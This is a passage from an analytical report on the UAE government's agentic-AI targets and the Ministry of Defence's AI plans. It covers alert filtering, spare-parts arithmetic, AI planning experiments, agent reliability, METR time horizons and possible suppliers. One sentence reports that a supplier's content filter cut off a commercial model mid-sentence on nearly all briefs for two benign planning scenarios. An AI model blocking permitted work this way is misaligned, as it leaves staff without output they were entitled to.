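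A minister assessed on speed has a strong incentive to start with small processes such as parking permits. This may be reasonable, because small processes are a safe place to learn and a faulty permit does little damage. Staff hours are an imperfect measure too, because an official may take only ten minutes to approve a large payment, yet that approval matters more than a week of room bookings. A ministry could prevent most confusion by publishing the number of processes, the hours they take and the share of cases that agents complete without a person. The federal announcements do not require any of these figures.

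### Progress so far

By early December 2026, a little under a third of the two years had passed, and the government does not appear to have published a figure for how much of its work it had converted. Officials should be able to calculate one. They finished a first inventory of services, operations and tasks by September, so they have something to divide by. The ministerial council also discussed the results of connecting ministries to FedAI in October, Al Bayan reported, along with a timetable for launching AI assistants. The published account of that meeting does not say how many ministries had connected. (That discussion came six weeks before the Cabinet approved FedAI, so some ministries had probably been trying it out beforehand.)

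The government's published figures of 80,000 employees to train, 17 partners and four agents are measures of effort. The closest thing to a progress figure came from outside the federal government. Sultan Al Jaber, Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology and head of the Abu Dhabi state oil company ADNOC, reported at the May retreat that the company had 115 AI agents in functions such as personnel, finance and procurement. It had trained 20,000 employees, who had built 3,000 working models, about one for every seven people trained. He put the use of agentic AI at 80% over the previous 90 days. The summary of his talk does not define "use", so the figure might mean that four in five employees had opened a tool at least once. A federal figure based on that definition could easily pass 50% and show little about how much work AI agents had taken over.

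The government has promised to convert half of its services and operations to models based on agentic AI, or supported by it, in which people could still do much of the work. Press coverage has sometimes gone further than the official wording. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, reported that the Cabinet had approved the country's first comprehensive strategy for agentic AI together with FedAI, and described the goal as running half of government operations on AI agents.

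The count of agentic services could also jump with little change in how the work is done. On 25 November the Cabinet approved Mira, an AI assistant for the public, as the only platform for federal government services, according to Aletihad. Gulf News reported that it will be available in March 2027. If the government counted every service available through Mira as agentic, it could report most of its services as converted in one month, even if clerks still processed requests as before.

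### Whether the target covers the Ministry of Defence

The wording of the May framework is the best evidence that the target applies to the Ministry of Defence. The Cabinet defined the roles of "each ministry and federal entity", and the Prime Minister spoke of "all ministries and federal entities". The Ministry of Defence is a federal ministry, so on an ordinary reading "each ministry" includes it. The announcements of 23 April and 18 May mention no exemption for defence or classified work.

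That omission is only weak evidence. Both announcements are press summaries of long meetings that also covered biofuel, ivory and electric car chargers. A press office would probably leave out a clause on classified work, and a government could also put it in a separate, unpublished decision.

Sheikh Hamdan's attendance is weak evidence, since his other positions could explain it. He attended the May briefing, the November event for FedAI's partners, and the Cabinet meetings of 23 April, 18 May and 25 November. He repeated the 50% target on X on 27 November, but he referred to "our government entities" in general and did not mention his own ministry. The summary of the May retreat names the interior minister among those attending but does not name Sheikh Hamdan. This omission means very little, because the summary names only a handful of the more than 400 people who were there.

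Several features of the project fit a defence ministry poorly. The first package covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a defence ministry has few of these. Official reports describe workstreams for services, operations and institutional support, strategic government work, AI and data, and training, but none for defence or security. FedAI would also be poorly suited to holding military secrets. Sovereign hosting protects data from foreign control, but a ministry also has to keep classified files from other ministries and contractors, so it would probably want its own closed copy of the platform. If the ministry had just received a binding order, it might have been expected to cite it when announcing its own projects. It did not, although officials may have written the statement before the order came.

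The target could also cover the ministry without obliging it to convert half of its own work. Under the May framework, the teams are to transform "at least 50 per cent of the federal services and operations", which could mean half in each ministry or half across the government as a whole. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the federal government has 1,000 processes and the Ministry of Defence has 50 of them. The government could meet a collective target by converting 500 of the other 950, about 53%, and none of the ministry's.

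The government could equally leave classified work out of the count. If the ministry listed 40 ordinary processes and left out 60 classified ones, it could convert 20 and report 50%, although it had converted only 20% of the total. This would be a reasonable way to protect secrets, but the percentage would be almost meaningless to anyone who did not know how many processes were left out.

It is easier to judge whether the target reaches the armed forces. The official target uses the same ambiguous Arabic word for "operations", *amaliyat*, but the June workshop grouped operations with "institutional support" in one workstream, which suggests the word refers to personnel, finance and purchasing.

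The training figures also suggest that most military personnel are outside the programme. If the 80,000 employees in training included all of the roughly 63,000 active military personnel, only about 17,000 places would remain for every civilian ministry and authority in the federation, which seems far too few. The ministry's civilian staff could still be included.

The target probably covers the ministry's ordinary administration, such as recruitment, purchasing and dealings with suppliers, but not military operations. It is much less certain whether the ministry has to convert half of that administration. The Cabinet's full list of first-phase services and the names of the bodies connected to FedAI would help to answer this. Mira may provide the first public evidence. If it is the exclusive platform for federal services, any service the ministry offers to conscripts or suppliers should appear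 there after March 2027, unless the government has exempted it.

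## How AI is used in planning, data analysis and resource management

The ministry has not disclosed which AI systems it uses or plans to buy. Gulf News named only the functions: planning, data analysis and resource management. Other armed forces, mainly those of the United States, have published more about how AI performs in this kind of work, and their experience gives a reasonable idea of what the ministry could expect.

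Much of the use of AI in planning, data analysis and resource management is office work on military subjects. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to list military uses for language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, and critically assessed its answers. They also studied which of these uses an organisation could build with Microsoft's ordinary cloud services. They concluded that language models' ability to summarise and draft text directly supports many applications, while their other features have narrower uses.

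### Data analysis

Analysts in a defence ministry must find the few important items among many radar tracks, satellite images, patrol reports and cyber alerts. AI software typically converts these items to a common format and groups those that concern the same object or person. It then scores each one and sends those with high scores to an analyst as a queue of alerts, a map or a written summary.

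Real threats are rare among the reports a military headquarters receives, so even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alerts. Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 20 describe real threats. Its filter catches 95% of the threats and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports. It raises 19 true alerts (95% of 20) and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,980), so only about 9% of its alerts are real.

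The filter is still worth having. If an analyst needs five minutes per report, reading all 10,000 would take 833 hours, while the 219 alerts take about 18. But the analysts will dismiss ten or eleven alerts for every one they act on, and after a few weeks they may start dismissing alerts too quickly. They will also miss about one threat a day among the 9,781 reports that nobody reads.

The result depends heavily on how many threats there are, even if the filter stays the same:

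| Real threats in 10,000 reports | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2 | 200 | 1% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 49% |

A filter could appear to work very well in tests on records from March 2026, when Iran was firing dozens of drones a day at the UAE, but overwhelm its users with false alarms once the attacks eased. A buyer should ask how it performs in both periods.

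A high accuracy figure can also mislead a buyer. The filter in the example classifies 98% of reports correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would be correct 99.8% of the time. The number of threats missed and the share of alerts that are real are more useful figures. In this example, reducing false alarms helps the analysts most. If engineers cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2%, about half the alerts would be real. If they instead raised the catch rate from 95% to 100%, the analysts would see one more threat a day and about as many false alarms as before.

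Another option is to run a second filter over the 219 alerts. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 18 true alerts and only 4 false ones. In practice, two filters often share training data or sensors, so if one misclassifies a flock of birds as a drone, the other may too.

Written summaries can fail in a different way, by presenting a guess as fact. A patrol boat might report a "possible" drone launch from a fishing vessel. If the software drops the word "possible", headquarters reads that a fishing vessel launched a drone. A second summary that draws on both the original report and the first summary may count them as two separate sources, although both come from one sailor's sighting.

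*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on packets of ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis, in which some reports were unconfirmed and some figures conflicted. Military planners had listed specific mistakes in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. In the part of the task that deals with known facts, the models made the listed mistake 44% of the time. An analyst who relied on these summaries would need to check them against the original reports.

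### Resource management

A supply system needs data on what is in stock, how fast units use it and how long a new delivery takes. It uses this data to forecast demand and recommend when to order and how much. Much of this can be done without AI, for example with the standard calculation for spare parts.

Suppose a force uses an average of 4 vehicle filters a day, and daily use typically varies from that average by about 2 (the standard deviation). A new delivery takes 30 days. The supply officer wants to know how low the stock can fall before reordering.

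Average use over 30 days is 4 × 30 = 120 filters. If the officer waited to reorder until 120 were left, the stock would run out early about half the time, so some extra stock is needed. Busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the variation over 30 days is 2 × √30, or about 11 filters, rather than 2 × 30. To be 95% sure of having enough, the officer multiplies 11 by 1.645, a standard value from the normal distribution, and gets a safety stock of 18. The reorder point is 120 + 18 = 138 filters.

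Then a war starts on the day the stock reaches 138, and use doubles to 8 a day. The filters last 17 days, but the delivery arrives on day 30, so the vehicles go without new filters for 13 days and the force is about 102 filters short. The safety stock was meant for ordinary variation and covers only about two days of wartime use.

Software could detect the change quickly, because three days in a row at around 8 would be very unusual for a part that averages 4. But a filter ordered on day 3 still arrives on day 33, so an early warning helps only if someone can act on it, for example by moving stock from another base, rationing the filters or paying for air freight.

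| Situation | Reorder point |
|---|---|
| Demand of 4 a day, delivery in 30 days | 138 |
| The same, but delivery time varies by about 5 days | 158 |
| Demand of 8 a day, delivery in 30 days | 258 |
| Demand of 8 a day, delivery in 45 days | 382 |

All four rows assume that daily demand varies by 2 and that one day's demand does not affect the next. War upsets both assumptions, because a bad day at the front is often followed by another. Five days of uncertainty in delivery time raises the safety stock from 18 to 38, and attacks on Gulf shipping could easily delay a delivery by longer than that.

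Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past records, can improve forecasts when demand depends on many factors. It might find that filters clog faster in dust storms and that helicopters use more parts after long flights over the sea. It works poorly for events that rarely appear in those records. For example, a model trained on the UAE's peacetime use of air defence missiles would have forecast a need for almost none in March 2026.

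Predictive maintenance uses software to estimate how likely an individual machine, such as an engine, is to fail soon. Sensors record the engine's vibration, temperature and pressure, and the software compares the readings with those that preceded earlier failures. A mechanic then decides whether to replace a part. Mechanics may throw away good parts if the software overestimates the risk, or leave failing ones in place if it underestimates it. When engines rarely fail, the software has few failures to learn from.

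The American armed forces have been trying to replace parts based on forecasts of when they will fail since an interim policy of 2002, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The auditors reviewed guidance and budgets, interviewed maintenance officials and visited units that were trying the method. They found that the services were running pilot programmes but did not regularly use forecasts to replace parts.

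Officials told the auditors that predictive maintenance could reduce unplanned repairs and might have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets. But their experience with it was limited, and the services generally did not measure whether it worked. Supply rules also tended to make units wait for a part to break before ordering another, which defeats the purpose of predicting the failure.

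GAO made 16 recommendations, and 7 were still open in January 2026. Six of the seven concern measuring success or monitoring results. The Army expected it might develop its measures of success in 2027, 25 years after the first policy. The Navy had done better than the Army. It tracks maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and its guidance has required annual reports on such measures since April 2025.

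GAO (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in March that American military readiness had declined over two decades, partly because the forces had to maintain old systems while buying new ones. Better forecasts of engine failure would help with only part of that problem. The simplest lesson for the UAE is to record repair times and breakdowns before installing the software, since nobody can reconstruct a reliable baseline afterwards.

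### Planning

Military planning starts with many documents: orders from a higher headquarters, intelligence reports, lists of available forces, legal limits and the commander's guidance. In American doctrine, the staff first states the problem, a step called mission analysis. It then drafts several "courses of action", each setting out which units would do what, where and in what order. The staff tests these against likely enemy reactions, compares them and recommends one to the commander.

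A language model can draft options for a mission once it has the relevant documents. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, a research system that accepts mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. Its developers put military doctrine into the model's instructions, so they did not have to retrain it. Ordinary software can then check anything that has a definite answer, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel for its route. Researchers have also proposed using AI wargames to judge the options, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026).

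Software can rank the options too, but the ranking depends on what the staff values. For example, a staff may have to move fuel to a damaged base. Going by road scores 8 out of 10 for speed and 4 for safety, while going by sea scores 5 for speed and 8 for safety. If speed counts for 60% of the total, the road scores higher, by 6.4 to 6.2. If speed and safety count equally, the sea scores higher, by 6.5 to 6. The software can calculate these totals, but a commander has to decide how much risk an earlier delivery is worth, and that decision is hidden if the ranking doesn't show the weights.

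#### The US Air Force experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI planning tools against people in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, planners and software had to plan strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools therefore produced about 400 times as many plans per minute.

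Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A planner needs expertise to notice an error like that, unlike an obvious one such as sending tanks to intercept aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as the people, although its developers had only two weeks to build it. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. Both accounts can be true, because human plans also contain errors.

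Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be flawed. Staff could not read all the solutions, so they would see a short list that other software had selected.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, seven teams, six of them from industry, brought tools to Las Vegas and worked with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's account, the people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the options from the best of them were viable.

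The comparison is uneven because it sets the best of several tools against the typical performance of the people, in a scenario that was deliberately hard on them. The colonel in charge explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers gave participants unfamiliar problems, put them under time pressure and had them read about 20 pages beforehand. Many participants forgot or misremembered what they had read. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

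The winning software also relied on its developers, who had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written material into a form it could process. A headquarters under attack would not have time for this, so somebody would need to have done it in advance. The simulation also did not fully model weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure may therefore leave out some errors of the kind General Claude described.

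None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. The experiment is still good evidence that AI can help with a narrow planning problem when the data are clean and the answers are easy to check. A lieutenant who took part called some of the results "80% solutions", which gave the staff something to improve.

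#### A test of mission analysis

MA-Bench tests models on an earlier and less structured part of planning, when staff work out what the problem is. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, had military planners write ten fictional crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief. Each model had to write its brief in no more than 3,000 words, and another model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs.

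The best model met 62% of the requirements. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58% for points that a single document stated outright, 49% for points that required combining several facts, and 33% for judgments the models had to infer. The models were good at listing constraints but poor at identifying what the commander would need to find out before deciding.

About six in ten failures were omissions. In one packet, a table named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, and a busy officer could easily miss what it leaves out. It would be little help to a colleague who had to call those governments to ask for landing rights.

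Giving five of the models more time to reason did not fix this. Their scores changed by at most 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1, and sometimes fell. Scores rose when the researchers removed the word limit, so some of the omissions came from a lack of space.

One limitation of the test is that the planners wrote no briefs of their own, so nobody knows whether a human staff would have scored 62% or 95%. Another is that the grading involves judgment. When four planners marked the same 190 items, they split evenly on 26. On the other 164, GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority 78% of the time. The test covers models available by October 2026, and later ones may do better.

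The scores of 62% on MA-Bench and 97% in Las Vegas measure performance on different tasks. In Las Vegas the tools searched for answers to a problem the organisers had set, whereas in MA-Bench the models had to identify what mattered. The ministry's phrase "support planning" could cover either task. On this evidence, letting AI propose six ways of rerouting aircraft would be much safer than letting it write the only summary of a crisis that a commander reads.

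Neither test shows that a plan is lawful or wise. A plan with enough fuel, the right sensors and perfect timing can still endanger civilians unnecessarily. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that commercial benchmarks are poorly suited to military planning, which rarely has a single correct answer. It instead examines whether models avoid the worst decisions in a simulated crisis.

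### How reliable agents are

In all these tests, the software passed its output to a person. An AI agent would carry on to the next step, and small error rates add up quickly over many steps.

Suppose an AI agent manages a purchase in 20 steps, from checking the stock to placing the order. Each step succeeds 99% of the time, and an error at any step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the agent completes the purchase correctly 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. To get 95% of purchases right, it would need to be about 99.7% reliable at each step.

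By the same arithmetic, if software performed each of the Air Force's 13 planning steps correctly 97% of the time, the rate the best tool reached on a single step, about 67% of the finished plans would be free of errors.

Checking an agent's work after each step makes it much more likely to finish a task correctly. If an agent is 95% reliable at each step and a reviewer catches four out of five of its errors before the next step begins, the effective reliability of each step is 99% and the success rate over 20 steps goes back up to 82%. The reviewer could be a person or, for something like a price limit, a simple program. But if a person has to check all 20 steps, the ministry may save very little time.

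The calculation simplifies how real agents behave. They can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. Their errors can also cluster, since an agent that misreads a part number at the start may repeat the error in every later document. The calculation is best used as a warning against judging an agent by its success at single steps.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, measures whole tasks instead. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant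 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of task leading models could complete had doubled every four months on the original tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Progress this fast makes any fixed judgment about agents risky. A system that fails a trial at the ministry in January could pass it in June. But an 8-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do any job that takes a person 8 hours. METR warns that its original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are also self-contained, with clear instructions, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing how the organisation operates.

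A success rate of 50% is also far too low for most of what a ministry does. METR also publishes a horizon for 80% reliability, but not for 99%, which would take many more tasks to measure accurately. But in METR's tests on tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If other agents behave this way, a ministry could use repeated trials to find out which tasks it can safely hand over.

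The meaning of the scale is open to question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty does not rise evenly with time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, but difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

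Results from daily work are more modest than benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark figures with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. From the benchmarks, he estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes).

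The gap is probably somewhat smaller than those ratios imply. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on another index, not from a direct METR measurement, and he lists the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and its direction is consistent with METR's own warning. Tasks at a defence ministry are probably more like the untidy work inside a company than like a benchmark.

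Judgment also remains a weak point. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. But METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

AI agents look most promising for tasks whose results can be checked against a rule or a record, such as matching an invoice to a delivery. They are much less suited to deciding which of two bases should get the last spare radar. The ministry could also let an agent prepare an order but require an official to approve it, which would limit the damage from an error at any earlier step.

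### Classified networks and incompatible data

Armed forces keep much of their most useful data on classified networks, separate from the internet. Security staff must examine a company's latest model before it can be connected to one of these networks, and Breaking Defense reported that certification might take months. The US Air Force avoided this delay in Las Vegas by using unclassified approximations of its real networks and data. This let outside companies take part, but nobody tested the tools in the conditions where officers would use them.

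Certification delays matter more for AI than for most software. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, a model that spent eight months in certification would come out with about a quarter of the time horizon of the newest public models. Updates cause the same problem, because a new version can behave differently from the certified one.

One solution is to run a downloadable model on the ministry's own computers. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* mentions MilChat, a system that gives military staff information about enemy equipment without an internet connection. Its developers adapted a small Chinese open model, Qwen-7B-Chat, using military data.

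A ministry might not lose much quality by running a model locally. In MA-Bench, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.505, compared with 0.574 for the best model overall, and the uncertainty in the scores is large enough to account for the difference. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also found that the supplier's content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model, mid-sentence on every brief for one crisis and on four of five for another. Local models avoid this problem, which would make a tool too unreliable for planning staff. They do not resolve Omar Al Olama's worry about poisoned training data, because the ministry would still not know what data the developer had used.

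Incompatible data may be the harder problem to fix. One unit might log a drone at 02:10 in Coordinated Universal Time, while another logs the same drone at 06:10 in UAE time. If the software doesn't correct for the four-hour difference, it counts two drones. Names cause similar trouble because Mohamed, Mohammed and Muhammad may be spellings of one person's name or the names of three different people.

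Supply records are no easier to work with. Suppose two bases each hold 69 of the 138 filters in the earlier example, but one lists them under the manufacturer's number and the other under a military stock number. The software would treat them as two different parts, each with half the necessary stock, and recommend ordering more of both. An experienced storekeeper would know they were the same filter, but may never have written it down.

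Staff have to agree on common part numbers, time formats and definitions, and then correct the old records, which takes a long time. The winning team in Las Vegas did a small version of this work before the experiment began. Kuwait's National Guard appears to be addressing the problem directly. In April 2026 it signed a contract that combines a database upgrade with data analysis and risk prediction tools, according to Al Defaiya's *Kuwait’s National Guard Signs AI Deal to Upgrade Military Databases* (2026). The UAE ministry has promised "digital infrastructure", which could include similar work, but it has not mentioned any plan to clean up or connect its records.

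## The partners, named and unnamed

The ministry named none of the "strategic partners" that are to help with its AI projects. Gulf News mentioned only "a group" of them, which could include software companies, universities, other government bodies or foreign armed forces. The federal government has been more open about its civilian programme. It named the 17 companies that joined FedAI. MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, publicised its agreement to help train federal employees.

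Wartime secrecy may explain why the ministry named no partners. The ministry may also have had little to disclose in April, because officials often call an organisation a partner long before signing a contract with it.

The partners probably deal with Major General Mubarak Saeed Al Jabri. Al Jundi, the ministry's magazine, gives his title as Assistant Undersecretary of State for Digital Transformation, Technology and Artificial Intelligence in a report on a conference he opened. His remit matches the supervising office's word for word, so he very likely runs that office. However, the April reports called the post an assistant minister of state and did not name its holder. If Al Jundi's version of the title is correct, he would normally report to the ministry's undersecretary, Lieutenant General Al Alawi.

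### Candidates in the UAE

The best evidence that a company is a partner would be a contract or official statement linking it to the April projects. Other defence work for the ministry is weaker evidence. A suitable product or a local office is very weak evidence, because many companies have one.

By this standard, the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body, is a strong candidate. In November 2022 its secretary-general signed a cooperation agreement with Mohammed Al Bowardi, then Minister of State for Defence Affairs, according to Al Defaiya's *UAE Ministry of Defence, Advanced Technology Research Council Sign Cooperation Agreement* (2022). The two sides agreed to collaborate on advanced research and exchange expertise in AI. They also wanted Emirati companies to have priority when the state buys products for the armed forces. Al Jundi's *Ministry of Defence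 signs cooperation agreement with ATRC* lists the same terms. But the agreement predates the April announcement by more than three years and covers AI only in general terms.

ATRC's applied research arm, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), makes the Falcon family of open language models, which the ministry could run on its own computers. TII has also promoted three Abu Dhabi start-ups that debuted at the 2026 Eurosatory arms fair in Paris. One of them, CENTAURE.AI, sells software that combines feeds from existing cameras and sensors into a single view, detects threats and recommends or carries out a response. Airports might want this software as well as military bases.

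The Tawazun Council for Defence Enablement signed the 2021 research agreement with Britain under its former name, the Tawazun Economic Council. It develops the defence industry and already connects researchers, manufacturers and the armed forces, so the oversight office would have good reason to work with it. In July 2025 it agreed with ATRC to run joint programmes on AI, autonomous systems, secure communications and advanced materials, according to Aletihad's *Tawazun, Advanced Technology Research Council sign agreement on national defence R&D* (2025). A Tawazun director spoke of "strategic partners" eleven days after the April announcement, but he was describing a microchip project, and Emirati officials often use the phrase.

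The UAE government created EDGE, a state-owned arms group, in 2019 by combining 25 defence manufacturers, with defence sovereignty as one of its main goals, as Cranny-Evans reported in *UAE combines defence manufacturers into new Edge group*. Its chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, told Breaking Defense in *EDGE CEO talks company’s role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships* (2026) that the UAE had used EDGE's "soft-kill" systems against Iranian drones during the war with Iran. These systems jam a drone's radio link or satellite navigation instead of shooting it down. EDGE may also sell the ministry software for planning or managing stores, but its success with jammers isn't evidence that it does.

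EDGE's AI work also includes weapons and drones. EDGE and SIRBAI, which makes drone-swarm software, have agreed to study how that software could work on EDGE's aircraft, according to Al Hammadi in *SIRBAI, EDGE team up to boost AI-powered drone swarm capabilities*. Even if the study leads to a product, a drone swarm has little to do with the functions the ministry listed in April.

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and its subsidiary Core42 are a better match for office work because they sell the computing it requires. In September 2026 Core42 agreed with TII to develop cybersecurity tools and keep sensitive data inside the UAE, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Core42 and TII partner to boost UAE digital sovereignty*. A ministry that did not want to run all its own servers could easily choose Core42. But the agreement concerns government and business customers in general, so for now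 Core42 is only a plausible supplier.

The published accounts of these agreements give no values. Without values, it is hard to tell a working programme from a signing ceremony.

### defenseAI

defenseAI's products match the ministry's list unusually well. The company held its public launch in Abu Dhabi on 23 November 2026, after three years of working without publicity, according to Technical Review Middle East's *UAE sovereign military AI expands as defenseAI launches C5I suite*. The state news agency distributed the story five days later, and Emirates 24|7 carried it. The company has more than 100 engineers. If it worked quietly for three years, it must have started in about late 2023, well before the war and the ministry's announcement.

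defenseAI sells a "C5I" system, which usually stands for command, control, communications, computers, cyber and intelligence. Commanders use the software and networks in such a system to see a situation, make decisions and give orders. defenseAI's software is meant to combine data from sensors, allies and separate networks into one picture, help staff plan a response and follow events "through to final engagement", which in military language usually means firing at a target.

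| Product | Function, according to the company | Closest item on the ministry's April list |
|---|---|---|
| battlemindAI | Battle management; the backbone of the suite | None |
| battleviewAI | Situational awareness and analysis of the battlespace | Data analysis |
| battleplanAI | Support for planning and decisions when time is short | Planning |
| battlereadyAI | Operational readiness of forces and systems | Resource management, in part |

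The match is less impressive than it looks, because almost any company that sells software to military headquarters will offer planning and data tools. The suite also includes battle management, which goes well beyond what the ministry promised.

The National's *UAE's defenseAI pledges 'unified operational picture' on the battlefield* (2026) describes the design as open and modular, for operations that cannot rely on a single network, system or location. Such a design would be valuable after the Iranian strikes on data facilities, as long as the customer runs the software in more than one place.

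Hisham Fadel, the founder and chief executive of defenseAI, claims that the company has "systems already in the field". Aletihad's *«defenseAI» تطلق أعمالها رسمياً في الدولة* (2026) is vaguer, reporting in Arabic that the company has activated and begun operating its first systems. Either wording could describe a system that an Emirati air defence unit uses daily, a trial with a foreign army, or software that ran during one exercise.

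No launch report appears to name the ministry, or anyone else, as a customer. An unannounced Emirati customer seems fairly likely, because the UAE's own forces are the obvious first buyer and three years is a long time to pay engineers without sales. But patient investors could have covered those costs. Any such customer could be the General Headquarters or an intelligence service rather than the ministry, and it could have bought the software before the ministry's programme existed. If defenseAI named one user and said how long the system had run there, its claim would be much more convincing.

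### Foreign suppliers and the Major Defense Partnership

The American arms company Lockheed Martin signed an agreement with Tawazun on 7 May 2026 to set up a facility in the UAE for designing and assembling chiplets, small chips that are combined into a single processor. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that EDGE and Khalifa University would take part, and that the university would host a research centre to train Emiratis in chip design. The first use described in the announcement is in weapons rather than the ministry's office work, with HALCON, an EDGE company, putting the processors into targeting and guidance systems. The announcement gives no value for the deal. Under a separate agreement with Tawazun, Lockheed Martin will help set up a cybersecurity centre.

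BigBear.ai, a Virginia company that sells AI for defence and intelligence, has opened its first Middle East office in Abu Dhabi, according to Middle East AI News' *BigBear.ai opens Abu Dhabi office for Middle East expansion*. The office is supposed to work on travel and trade security. BigBear.ai could supply the ministry, as could the American cloud companies that belong to FedAI, but an office in Abu Dhabi is weak evidence that it will.

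American companies also benefit from the US-UAE Major Defense Partnership. In September 2024, the United States designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner and concluded a framework agreement on defence trade and helping the two militaries work together, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). In May 2025, at the ministry's headquarters in Abu Dhabi, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Mohamed Al Mazrouei, the UAE's Minister of State for Defence Affairs, signed a letter of intent to establish a comprehensive partnership, according to Hit 96.7's *UAE, US strengthen defence partnership*.

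In the letter of intent, the two sides agreed to explore a phased framework for readiness, innovation and the ability to operate together, without a treaty obliging either to defend the other. They also announced an initiative between Tawazun and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces.

The partnership also links the UAE with the Texas National Guard in air and missile defence, cybersecurity, disaster response and operational planning, according to The National's *UAE Defence Ministry signs military partnership with US* (2025). The April announcement also mentions planning, but this overlap means little because every armed force plans. Al Mazrouei's own signature on the letter is more significant. If the ministry's unnamed partners include an American organisation, the letter gives it an obvious basis for working with them.

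### Task Force Talon Synapse

On 28 July 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced a more specific AI project, an agreement with the UAE to establish Task Force Talon Synapse. According to CENTCOM (2026), this is the first bilateral task force for speeding up the development of military AI applications. About 20 Americans and Emiratis with expertise in AI, data and cybersecurity will work together in Abu Dhabi. They will focus on using AI to support intelligence work, protect critical infrastructure and monitor regional security.

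An even split would put about seven people on each area. A team of this size can choose products, connect them to data and test them with a few units, but it would struggle to write and maintain a large system. It would probably depend on companies for that, and CENTCOM officers met AI industry leaders during a visit to the region in June.

The only Emirati named in the announcement is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the National Security Adviser. He discussed the idea in 2025 with Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander. Sheikh Tahnoon has also chaired G42, but he does not run the Ministry of Defence. CENTCOM officers also met Emirati defence officials in June, but the announcement does not name those officials or their organisation. The ministry may contribute staff to the task force, but on this evidence it did not start the project.

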